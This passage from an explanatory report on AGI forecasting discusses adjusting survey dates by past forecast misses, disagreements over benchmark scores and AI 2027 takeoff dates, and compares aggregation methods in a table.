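Correcting AGI forecasts by the size of these misses can produce dates that have already passed. AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose results went online in September 2026, asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median, as Todd reports it, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Taking 28 years off the 2047 date for HLMI would move it to 2019, and shrinking the expected wait in proportion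 would move it to 2025.

The correction fails because forecasters who were wrong about mathematics weren't necessarily as wrong about surgery or running a company. HLMI requires AI to be able to do all of these, so its date depends on whichever comes last. Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, which has been correct so far.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher AI test scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show which to trust. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they think the tests are a poor guide to it. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil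 disagree in roughly this way, and test scores won't show which of them is right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did turn their score into dates, putting the scenario's takeoff to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. They could do this because *AI 2027* already describes a path from test scores to superintelligence. The new dates are reliable only if that path is accurate, which nobody has been able to check.

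### What each method keeps the same

The methods differ mainly in which sources of change they remove:

| Method | Held fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's weighted average | Weights and formula, once chosen | Target, forecasters and date of each forecast |
| Dashboard of platform questions | Averaging rule | Questions included, people forecasting, sometimes the statistic |
| FutureSearch's chart | Most of the forecasters | Exact target and timing of revisions |
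| Sarma and colleagues' comparison of directions | Only the direction counts | Wording, people, statistic and size of the shift |
| Scoring short-range questions | Question, deadline and outcome | Who forecast, and how the result bears on AGI |

A matched panel such as LEAP keeps both the people and the question the same, but LEAP's panelists have answered its AGI question only once. Until they answer it again, an analyst who needs a combined series can more safely combine changes in forecasts than the forecast dates themselves. This means measuring how much each source's forecast moved over the same period, excluding any source that changed what it was forecasting, and counting forecasters who work together as one.
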